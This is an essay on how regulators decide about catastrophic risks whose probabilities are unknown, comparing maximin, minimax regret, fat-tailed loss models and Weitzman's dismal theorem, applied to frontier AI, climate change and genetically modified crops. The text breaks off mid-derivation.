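# Regulating catastrophic risks that cannot be priced: precaution, restraint and frontier AI

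## What regulators know and do not know about catastrophic risk

Most safety regulation deals with harms that have happened often enough to count, such as road deaths or the side effects of common medicines. Catastrophic-risk regulation deals with technologies that could cause enormous or irreversible damage of a kind that has seldom or never occurred. Regulators faced this problem with nuclear power in the twentieth century and now face it with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

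Regulators face a technology that promises large gains but might also cause a catastrophe. A rule that delays or forbids it deprives people of some of those gains. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and sometimes about how bad it could get. Better evidence may emerge if regulators wait, but the catastrophe may happen in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey on which more than 100 independent experts advised, calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

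### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. He called all other situations "uncertainty" and thought they usually arose because a case was too nearly unique to be grouped with others. Economists now use "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

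Later debates often overlook Knight's concession that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to the conduct of someone facing a single case, who simply forms an estimate and acts on it. Risk is special because people can pool it. An insurer covering ten thousand houses can predict fairly well how many will burn. Errors in unmeasurable judgements also tend to even out over a lifetime of decisions, so Knight doubted that a sensible person would treat any case as wholly isolated, except where a whole fortune or a life was at stake. A catastrophe that could cripple a society falls under this exception because no later run of good luck would make up for it.

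In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) ranked examples by how uncertain they are. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately so. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about the price of copper in twenty years, the obsolescence of a new invention or the prospect of a European war, which began two and a half years later. He saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability for any of them.

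Regulators often know the range in which a probability lies but not where in that range it falls, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "bounded uncertainty". Analysts might be confident, for instance, that the chance of a disaster is between 1% and 10%, but unable to narrow it further. How much this helps depends on the width of the range. A probability between 1.99% and 2% can be treated in practice as a risk with a known probability, while a range of 1% to 99% is barely better than no range at all.

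Ignorance means that people cannot even list the possible outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, place frontier AI in this category and contrast it with drug approval. When an agency worries that a new drug will damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and how harmful it is. The open question is how often a given dose causes it. Many of the harms that frontier AI might cause have never happened and have not been imagined, so no one can assign them probabilities. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) makes the related point that discussions of "risk regulation" are often about uncertainty. Ignorance does not describe every AI danger equally well, however. An attack with a pathogen designed by AI is widely anticipated and is closer to Knight's uncertainty, because people can describe the event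 but cannot give its probability and have only a vague idea of its size.

Policy writers use "deep uncertainty" as a wider term for any situation where experts do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

### Whether every choice implies a probability

Some influential theorists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage (1972) treated probability as a measure of one person's confidence in a proposition, and proposed inferring it from the person's behavior. In his example, a person has a brown egg and a white egg, either of which may be rotten. An experimenter offers a dollar if the egg the person picks is good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If the person picks the brown egg, then for that person the brown egg is more likely to be good. Comparisons with bets on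 a coin that the person thinks is fair can turn such rankings into numbers. Someone who would rather bet on an event than on five heads in a row gives the event a probability above 1 in 32.

Savage objected on practical grounds to the rival view that only repeatable events have probabilities. It leaves people unable to calculate which action is most promising in a one-off case, even though they still have to act. The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, a regulator's decision always implies a probability. If a technology is worth $1 billion but might cause $100 billion of damage, an agency that licenses it based on expected gains has acted as though the chance of that damage were below 1%, even if no one there stated a probability.

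The philosopher Jon Elster accepted that one can always extract a probability from someone, but denied that anyone need act on it. A political scientist, if pressed, will give odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would base a decision on them. The theoretical case for treating beliefs as probabilities is also disputed. In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia describes Savage's great achievement as making it compelling that people *should* behave as though their beliefs were probabilities. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued that even this argument about what is rational relies on assumptions about behaviour that experiments have refuted.

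Elster's point seems more important for public rules. A bettor can act on his or her own confidence alone, but an agency has to justify itself to people who would have named a different probability. Savage accepted that two reasonable people with the same evidence may disagree in this way. The implied probability is a useful check on whether an agency's decisions are consistent with one another, but it adds no information about the technology.

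### Costs, benefits and prices

Cost-benefit analysis needs these numbers more than any other method does. It compares policies by adding up their "prospective advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its appropriate probability", as Keynes put it with some scorn.

In a hypothetical case, a safety rule costs $100 million a year and prevents an accident that would cost $50 billion. The rule breaks even if the accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 500. At 1 in 200, it saves $250 million a year on average, but at 1 in 1,000 it saves only $50 million, which is less than it costs. If analysts know only that the chance lies between 1 in 400 and 1 in 100, they can still conclude that the rule is worth having. But a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 includes the break-even point, so the calculation can't show whether the rule is worth having.

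An agency that insists on numbers may also leave out risks it cannot quantify, which has the same effect on its calculations as assigning them a probability of zero. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

Pricing a risk means making somebody pay a sum for running it. In the invented case, that sum is $250 million a year, the accident's cost times its probability. An insurer might charge roughly that amount plus a margin, or a government might levy it as a tax. A firm that expected a court to make it pay for all the damage would face the same expected cost. A firm that faces the full price will operate only if its gains exceed the expected harm, and it will buy any safety measure that costs less than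 it saves. The regulator can then leave much of the decision to the firm.

Firms seldom bear the full cost of a catastrophe. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. If the firm in the example owns $2 billion of assets, bankruptcy caps its loss at that amount, and the other $48 billion falls on neighbours, customers and taxpayers. The firm's own expected loss is then $10 million a year. A device that removed the danger for $100 million a year would be worth buying for society, but the firm would lose money by installing it. The firm can therefore take too much risk without being malicious or stupid. Knight remarked that modern society rests on the theory that people foresee better when the results fall on themselves. He added that one might doubt the facts, and in a catastrophe most of the results fall on other people anyway.

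### Fat tails

A long statistical record does not always make the calculation reliable. A distribution has a fat tail when its extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly, so that a few of them can dominate the average. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, gives the example of damage from US hurricanes. The normal distribution that best fits the data puts one storm in a hundred above $31.1 billion, yet three of the last 71 storms up to 2017 did more damage than that. With a fat tail, the worst event so far is also a poor guide to the worst still to come, because new records for disaster losses, unlike those for the 100-metre dash, can far exceed the old ones.

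Feedback is one source of fat tails. Farber gives the example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, where turning the volume down a little reduces the noise slightly, but turning it up a little makes the system shriek.

The simplest fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto law. Let X be the size of a loss, m the smallest loss that counts, and a a positive number, the tail exponent. For any x at or above m,

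P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

With a = 1, the chance of a loss more than ten times the minimum is 1 in 10, and the chance of one more than a hundred times the minimum is 1 in 100. The smaller a is, the more slowly these chances fall. The mean loss is am/(a − 1) when a exceeds 1. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite because the size of losses rises at least as fast as their probability falls. The following figures use m = 1.

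| Tail exponent a | Median loss | Chance of a loss above 10 | Chance of a loss above 100 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6 |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 8.9% | 0.8% | 21 |
| 0.95 | 2.1 | 11.2% | 1.3% | infinite |

The typical loss is almost the same in the top two rows. Out of a hundred recorded events, about six would exceed 10 in one case and about nine in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the mean, which cost-benefit analysis uses, rises from 6 to 21.

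Nobody can measure the exponent a precisely enough to make this harmless. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the standard error of the estimate as a divided by the square root of the number of observations, which is 0.12 for an estimate of 1.2 from a hundred observations. Moving a by one standard error either way gives a mean anywhere from about 4 to 13.5, and lowering it by two makes the mean infinite. Estimating a and deriving the mean from it is still better than averaging the recorded losses, because the exponent takes some account of rare events that the data do not yet contain, as *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains. Averaging is close to hopeless because it needs so many observations. For a = 1.13, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, estimate that it would take about a hundred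 trillion to match the reliability of thirty observations from a bell curve.

Some real catastrophes fall in or below this range. Newman's fit to the wars of 1816 to 1980 corresponds to an a of about 0.8. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC and found a tail equivalent to an a of about 0.6. Taken literally, both have infinite means. Deaths cannot have an infinite mean, because no war or epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as an upper limit on deaths in their estimate. Their corrected mean is 7 million deaths per epidemic, against 4.9 million from a simple average of the records. In practice, when a fitted tail has an "infinite mean", the average of one set of records is a poor guide to the average of the next.

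Farber concludes that fat tails blur risk into uncertainty. In theory, a Pareto loss is a case of risk, because the possible outcomes are known and a formula gives their probabilities. But the formula depends on an exponent, a, that can be estimated only loosely because extreme events are rare. Analysts may not even know whether the tail is fat. Newman warns that some quantities with a huge range, such as the sizes of forest fires, may not follow a power law up to their largest values. A regulator who is certain that a lies between 1.5 and 2 still knows that the mean lies between 2 and 3. If the range for a extends close to 1, however, the upper bound on the mean becomes very large, and for a technology that has never caused a catastrophe there are no observations from which to estimate a.

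### Two kinds of error

A regulator deciding under uncertainty can make a false positive, restricting something safe, or a false negative, permitting something dangerous. Unless the evidence improves, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. Much therefore depends on whether regulators require proof of safety or proof of danger. Taleb and his colleagues argue that where survival is at stake and harm can multiply through a whole system, as in a pandemic, regulators should ask for "evidence of no harm" rather than wait for evidence of harm, which arrives after the event. They reasonably limit this demand to that class of dangers, since few new technologies could meet it. False positives can harm people too, and Farber notes that overregulating a new technology can sometimes do more damage to public health than it prevents.

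The AI catastrophes at issue are mainly of two kinds: people using a model to build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks that would otherwise be beyond their skill, and AI systems acting outside human control. Carpenter and colleagues list both, alongside benefits that include faster drug discovery and better materials. The evidence on misuse has changed. In an exercise that the research organisation RAND reported in 2024, teams playing hostile groups planned biological attacks, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. In 2025, according to BISI's summary of the expert survey *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those test results reflect ignorance as much as danger, so they leave open which of the two errors a new rule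 would be.

Advocates of precaution would restrict a technology that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, even before anyone has shown that it does. Advocates of restraint would wait for evidence of a harm that a rule could reduce at acceptable cost. Others would write rules that tighten or loosen as evidence arrives, so that an early ban or licence can be revised.

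## The case for precaution when probabilities are unknown

The argument for precaution starts from cases in which nobody can supply the probability that cost-benefit analysis needs. Regulators can still compare the two mistakes they might make. If they restrict a technology that turns out to be safe, people lose some of its benefits for a time, and a later government can lift the restriction, but if they permit one that turns out to be dangerous, the loss may be enormous and permanent. The second mistake is much worse, so regulators have a reason to guard against it even when they have no idea how likely the danger is.

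In a hypothetical case that helps test this reasoning, a regulator must permit or restrict a technology that may be benign or dangerous. The figures are in units of social benefit, relative to a world where nobody had invented the technology.

| | Technology is benign | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 40 | −50 |

Unlike a ban, restriction here allows the uses that are easiest to supervise, so it keeps some of the benefit and lets through a little of the harm.

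### Maximin and the conditions for using it

The simplest precautionary rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 from permitting and −50 from restricting, so restricting is the maximin choice. That choice doesn't depend on probabilities or on the 60 units that restriction gives up if the technology is benign.

Maximin is not a sensible rule for every decision, since anyone who always followed it would never cross a road. The philosopher John Rawls, who gave the rule its best-known defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), agreed. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would occupy in it, and argued that they would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom. He thought maximin reasonable there because the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, they care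 little for anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a "core" precautionary principle, under which regulators should act to avoid the worst case when all three hold. In his illustration, option A either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and option B either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. When the odds are unknown, B looks like the sensible choice, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner thought climate change also met the conditions, because the climate system is too complex to yield reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could bear the cost of stabilising emissions.

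Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. Without that test, any imaginable disaster would justify any precaution, which is why the philosopher Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". The test is necessary, but it reintroduces probability, because calling a threat realistic means judging that its probability is not negligible. It also means that a small difference in probability can determine whether a threat settles the decision or is ignored. Still, regulators need much less knowledge to apply the test than to do a cost-benefit analysis, since they only have to judge whether the probability exceeds some small figure. People can argue from evidence about whether a language model could help a novice make a biological weapon, even if none of them can say how likely an attack is.

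*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured what people mean by precaution. It uses navigation to illustrate cautious practices that nobody could rank from weak to strong. That seems right about how people use the word, but Rawls's conditions could justify restriction in the cases that meet them even if people also use "precaution" for other things.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In the example, the regulator must care little about 60 units of benefit, which is easy if they represent slightly better entertainment but very hard if they represent a cure for a common cancer.

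### Rules that use more of the information

Maximin looks only at the worst outcome of each option. Economists have developed several rules that are cautious without being so single-minded.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one for decision-makers who have a range of probabilities in mind and no way of choosing among them. Under maxmin expected utility, as they called it, the decision-maker works out the average payoff of each option for every probability in the range, and then picks the option whose lowest average is highest. In symbols, the value of an option f is

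V(f) = min over p in P of E_p[u(f)]

where P is the set of probabilities under consideration, u(f) is the payoff and E_p is the average payoff if p is correct.

In the example, let p be the chance that the technology is dangerous. Permitting is worth 100 − 1,100p on average and restricting is worth 40 − 90p, so the two are equal when p is about 5.9%. Suppose the regulator knows only that p lies between 1% and 10%. Both options do worst at 10%, where permitting is worth −10 and restricting is worth 31, so a regulator following the rule restricts. If the range is 1% to 5%, permitting is worth at least 45 and restricting at least 35.5, so the regulator permits. If the range is 0 to 100%, the rule becomes maximin. In this example, the rule amounts to ordinary cost-benefit analysis with the most pessimistic probability the regulator considers credible.

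Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow studied rules that depend on the best outcome as well as the worst. Such a rule gives weight α to the worst outcome and 1 − α to the best. Permitting then scores 100 − 1,100α and restricting scores 40 − 90α, so the rule favors restricting once α exceeds about 0.06. When α is 1, only the worst outcome matters and the rule is again maximin.

Farber's "α-precautionary principle" applies this weighting to the expected results of rival models. If the chance of danger is 1% under one credible model and 10% under another, permitting is worth 89 under the first and −10 under the second, while restricting is worth 39.1 and 31. The rule now restricts only if α is above about 0.55, because the most extreme possibilities are already excluded under both models. Officials who use the principle must decide which best and worst cases are worth considering and how pessimistic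 to be. Politicians and the public can understand these choices, and Farber suggests that a central oversight office could publish a standard α so that agencies don't each invent their own.

Farber applies the principle mainly to climate change. He supposes that the best case is a $1 trillion benefit from warming and the worst is the collapse of civilisation, a loss he puts at $1,000 trillion. Even an optimist who gives the worst case a weight of only 0.01 arrives at a loss of about $9 trillion, enough to justify a serious investment in prevention. (Farber cites an estimate of world consumption of $10^16, or $10,000 trillion, and by that estimate his worst case is ten times too small.) For nanotechnology, where the best case is also very good, the same principle supports safety research and limits on public exposure but probably not a halt to development.

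These calculations depend heavily on α and the worst case, and evidence may not settle either choice. In the two-outcome example, the regulator restricts only if α exceeds 0.06, for the same reason that the probability of danger has to exceed 5.9%. Choosing α therefore has the same effect as choosing a probability, although officials may defend it as a degree of caution. If the worst case were −10,000 instead of −1,000, the regulator would restrict at any α above 0.006, so deciding which disaster is the worst one worth considering strongly influences the policy.

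Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is the difference in value between its outcome and the best option's outcome in the same circumstances. Permitting the technology brings a regret of 950 if it is dangerous, and restricting it brings a regret of 60 if it is benign, so the rule favors restriction. Unlike maximin, it counts missed benefits as a loss.

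The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which policy it selects. Suppose someone proposes subsidising the technology, which would yield 2,000 if it is benign and −2,500 if it is dangerous. The maximum regret is now 2,450 for subsidising, 1,960 for restricting and 1,900 for permitting. The regulator rejects the subsidy but switches from restricting to permitting because it was proposed.

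| Rule, applied to the original example | Permit | Restrict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −1,000 | −50 | Restrict |
| Maxmin expected utility, danger between 1% and 10% | −10 | 31 | Restrict |
| Maxmin expected utility, danger between 1% and 5% | 45 | 35.5 | Permit |
| Weighted rule, α = 0.5 | −450 | −5 | Restrict |
| Weighted rule, α = 0.02 | 78 | 38.2 | Permit |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 950 | 60 | Restrict |

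Most of these results favour restriction because its worst outcome is mild. But restriction might also end in disaster, for instance if it blocks a technology that would have produced a vaccine to stop a pandemic. A third column adds that possibility.

| | Benign | Dangerous | Benign, and needed to stop a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Restrict | 40 | −50 | −1,000 |

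Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin ranks them equally. The other rules switch from restricting to permitting. Minimax regret does so because restricting could bring a regret of 1,100 and permitting at most 950. The weighted rule does so at every α below 1 because the worst cases are equal and permitting has the better best case. Critics have used cases like this to argue that precaution forbids every option.

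Advocates of precaution can reply that the third column must also pass the realistic-threat test. For many technologies it would fail, because a few years' delay will seldom do as much harm as the catastrophe that regulators fear. But where that catastrophe and a disaster caused by delay are both credible, the regulator has to ask which is more likely, a question maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

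The philosopher Martin Peterson proved in 2006 that some exact versions of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable rules of choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends the result to deep uncertainty and to outcomes whose values people cannot compare. For example, two policies might each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, but if catastrophe does not strike, one usually turns out well and the other usually turns out badly. Under one version that Stewart examines, both policies are acceptable because their chances of catastrophe are equal, though any sensible person would insist on the one that usually turns out well. Advocates can avoid this problem by using the other outcomes to break ties, but the resulting rule would require sacrificing any benefit, however large, for the slightest reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

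### Ruin and systemic harm

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base the case for precaution on what happens when people take a risk repeatedly. Their concern is ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. If a small chance of ruin seems acceptable today, the same reasoning will make it seem acceptable tomorrow, and a society that keeps accepting it will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

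Suppose that a technology exposes society to a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin in each year it survives to reach. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 years is under 1%. If the annual risk is 1 in 10,000, society has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years but only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000.

Taleb and his co-authors conclude from this that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". That goes too far, because ruin becomes certain only if the hazard persists. If the annual risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every century as people learn to control the technology, the chance of surviving forever is about 82%, though the remaining 18% chance of ruin would still be terrible. The argument is strong against dangers a society plans to live with indefinitely, or against a habit of accepting one new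 danger after another, but weaker against a danger that will soon pass.

The paper also argues that ruin is an effectively infinite loss because it destroys the whole future. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so no finite benefit could justify the risk. But if restriction also carries some chance of ruin, however tiny, both options have an infinite expected loss and the calculation cannot rank them, which is the same difficulty maximin has.

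The paper's test for which dangers call for precaution is more useful. Taleb and colleagues would keep the precautionary principle for harms that are both systemic and fat-tailed, and use ordinary risk management for the rest. Systemic harms spread through connected systems, as pandemics and financial crises do, while other harms stay where they occur, so society can count them, learn from them and recover. The test is attractive to regulators who have no probabilities, because scientists can often find out whether a harm could spread by studying how the parts of a system connect, without knowing how likely the harm is to start.

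The paper also challenges people who oppose precaution because they distrust scientific models. Doubt about a model widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions. When ruin is possible, the additional bad outcomes matter more than the additional good ones, because there are no gains after ruin. Someone sceptical of climate models should therefore want more caution.

Taleb, Read and colleagues apply their test to two technologies. They leave small amounts of nuclear energy to cost-benefit analysis, because researchers have studied its dangers extensively and the harm from an accident is largely local. They apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and breed with wild relatives, and nobody could then recall them. The Parrott Lab, a crop-science group at the University of Georgia, objected that this argument ignores biological constraints,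 and described the paper as the work of mathematicians with no background in biology. The biologist Trevor Charles also criticised the paper, and Taleb, Read and colleagues replied in *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014) that they had not attempted a statistical analysis anchored in biological experiments. But probability theory alone cannot establish whether a modified crop could spread ruin, because that is partly a question about biology.

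In the standard examples, Gardiner applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and Jon Elster used maximin to argue about nuclear power. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, writes that both examples now look "badly out of date". He takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies, not as a refutation of them.

### Four objections to maximin

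Sunstein criticizes precaution but defends maximin in special circumstances. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it would probably make people worse off. He allowed that it might make sense under Knightian uncertainty, and the 2024 article considers four objections to using it there.

Some critics find the argument trivial because people do not need a decision theory to justify paying a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein accepts that policy disputes are rarely so easy. Doing everything possible against climate change would raise energy prices and push people into poverty, and doing everything possible against pandemics might keep people at home indefinitely. The argument becomes interesting only when precautions require large sacrifices, and then it cannot rely on Rawls's assumption that people care little about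 what they give up.

Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. In one example, the first option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while the second guarantees something between very bad and just short of terrible. Maximin chooses the second. Sunstein replies that the example relies on stated probabilities, while he is defending maximin for situations where nobody can state them. He concedes that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin may be too strict because it ignores how small that chance is.

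A regulator who does have probabilities can take a more measured form of caution. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that a reasonable person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, while still giving some weight to good ones. For example, they might square the probability of the better outcome. In the original example, a regulator who did this would restrict at about a 3% chance of danger instead of 5.9%. Large enough benefits could still outweigh the danger. Buchak argues that regulators have an ethical reason to be this cautious, because they are choosing for future people whose attitudes to risk they cannot know, and should take a risk on a stranger's behalf only if every reasonable person would take it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) likewise argues that aversion to risk is a better foundation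 for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. This approach could justify a good deal of precaution, but a regulator with no probabilities cannot use it.

Other critics deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, for the reasons Savage and Friedman gave. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, applies their argument to government, where officials can refuse a bet but must still decide. He therefore calls deep uncertainty incoherent in practical policymaking and recommends numerical cost-benefit analysis with a careful explanation in words. Sunstein replies that choices reveal what people believe, which may have little to do with the true odds. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of Sunstein's two Labradors, but this would not show that the dogs never face uncertainty.

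The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that complete uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a rough range, such as a 1% to 5% chance of catastrophe. He largely agrees, but thinks there are exceptions, perhaps with a new technology or at the start of a pandemic. His concession matters because regulators who have a range can use a less drastic rule than maximin. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, for instance, the regulator in the example chose to permit when the range was 1% to 5%.

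For the cases that remain, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, with no known probabilities. Maximin would require a ban, which would be foolish because a country can easily absorb a $10 million loss. And if a society that faces many possible catastrophes spends whatever it takes to remove one, it may have nothing left for serious dangers that it knows are likely. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not cause very large losses. This is close to Rawls's position, except that regulators may care about the gains as long as they are not enormous.

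The original example fits this description, since restriction avoids a loss of 950 and gives up 60. It would no longer fit if permission could bring thousands of units of benefit, as some people expect of advanced AI.

### Applying the argument to AI

Several legal scholars think frontier AI meets the conditions. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, responds to commentators who say governments should ignore catastrophic AI risks because nobody can quantify them. Governments already regulate in areas such as climate change and pandemics, where they must also rely on rough estimates. Tokson recommends a maximin strategy for AI and prefers meaningful regulation now to waiting for better numbers.

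Tokson also defends the estimates. Researchers can break an extinction scenario into steps, such as building AI more capable than people, failing to align it with human goals, and losing out to it as other species have lost out to humans. They can then look for precedents for each step and multiply the probabilities. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more.

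These two arguments are in tension. If a 10% estimate of danger is good enough to act on, maximin is unnecessary, because restriction already has the higher expected value in the original example (31 against −10). If the estimate is not good enough, the case for regulation has to rest on how severe the harm could be, whether the threat is realistic and how little regulation would cost.

AI looks more like a systemic danger than a local one under the test that Taleb and his co-authors propose. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run, which limits governments' ability to contain it. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which are hard to make and which outsiders can monitor.

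The argument is of little help in choosing between restrictions. Tokson supported California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. The state's governor vetoed it in September 2024. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, not only its particular uses. Arbel, summarising the article, mentions licensing and review before release, possibly guided by maximin. Taken literally, maximin would favour whichever of these measures had the least bad worst case, even if a much cheaper one were almost as safe.

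Druzin and his co-authors go further and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They begin with the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Many environmental treaties contain similar language, and agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety apply the idea to health. Druzin and his co-authors infer that precaution has become a general principle of international law and covers existential risks of any kind.

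They combine this with the right to life. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interpreted that right as requiring states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. The threat need not be imminent. In a case against Australia, the committee considered the danger from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. Human-rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but it requires governments to protect people from what companies do, including, in some circumstances, people in other countries.

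Several rulings weaken the argument that precaution creates a legal duty to regulate AI. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a principle of general international law, and that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as one. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, held that a precautionary approach does not in itself shift the burden of proof. In cases about protecting particular individuals, the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk" to life. The Human Rights Committee did endorse precaution explicitly, but in a passage about the environment. A court would have to extend existing law considerably to find a duty to regulate AI.

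There is better support for the more modest claim that international law often *permits* a government to act before the science is settled. The World Trade Organization's appeal body has held that governments setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted risky AI models could cite such rulings if a trading partner complained, but precaution would not release it from its other trade obligations.

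Druzin and his co-authors also want developers to prove that their systems are safe before selling them, since developers have most of the relevant information. They acknowledge that this reading of the precautionary principle does not yet have enough international support. Even the milder duty leaves governments a lot of discretion. A "cost-effective" measure is the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and the Rio Declaration does not set that level for AI. One government might conclude that it had to license every frontier model, while another might conclude that it only had to test them and share the results.

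## The case for precaution from fat-tailed losses

Maximin and related rules replace ordinary cost-benefit analysis when probabilities are missing. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, kept cost-benefit analysis and found that it can also call for extreme caution, a result he named the dismal theorem. The argument also applies to other dangers that have no clear upper limit and whose size people must estimate from little experience.

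### How the theorem works

Weitzman compares today with one future date, about two centuries away. Consumption, meaning living standards after subtracting climate damage, is 1 today and C in the future. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little. Weitzman uses a standard formula in which this value, called marginal utility, is C^(−n), where n measures aversion to risk. With the common choice of n = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99% of it.

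Suppose people today could buy a guarantee of one extra unit of consumption at the future date. The most they should give up for it is

β × E[C^(−n)]

where β is a discount factor and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Weitzman uses this figure as his measure of how much future dangers should matter now.

The answer depends on the forecast of C. In Weitzman's main example, the growth of consumption (the logarithm of C) follows a bell curve with a known average. If people also knew the width of the curve, terrible outcomes would be rare enough to keep the figure finite. But they have to estimate the width from limited data, and they can never rule out that the true curve is much wider than it appears. A sensible forecast therefore averages over all the widths still possible, and most of its extreme outcomes come from the wide curves. The result is a Student's t-distribution, which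 looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails.

The probability that log consumption falls by a large amount y shrinks roughly like 1/y^m, where m rises with the amount of data. Marginal utility after such a fall is e^(ny). However large m is, marginal utility eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so average marginal utility is infinite. More data increase the size of fall at which this happens but cannot prevent it.

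Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He set a floor D under consumption, the level at which a society would die, as a person does from starvation, and based it on what people would pay to survive. Economists use such payments to estimate the "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. Weitzman puts this value very roughly at 100 times a person's yearly consumption. The corresponding multiple for a whole society is λ, which he calls the value of statistical civilization. When n is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% of today's consumption if λ is 100 and 0.1% if λ is 1,000.

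Formally, the theorem is that the value of the guaranteed unit rises without limit as λ does, for any finite amount of data. With a floor, that value is finite but depends on a number nobody knows how to measure.

### A simplified version

A simpler model, similar to one that Nordhaus (2010) used in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, makes this dependence easy to see. Let future consumption lie between 0 and 1, with density kC^(k−1). This means that 1/C follows the Pareto law with tail exponent k, so a smaller k makes disasters more likely. If an analyst ignores every outcome below some cutoff c, the average marginal utility is

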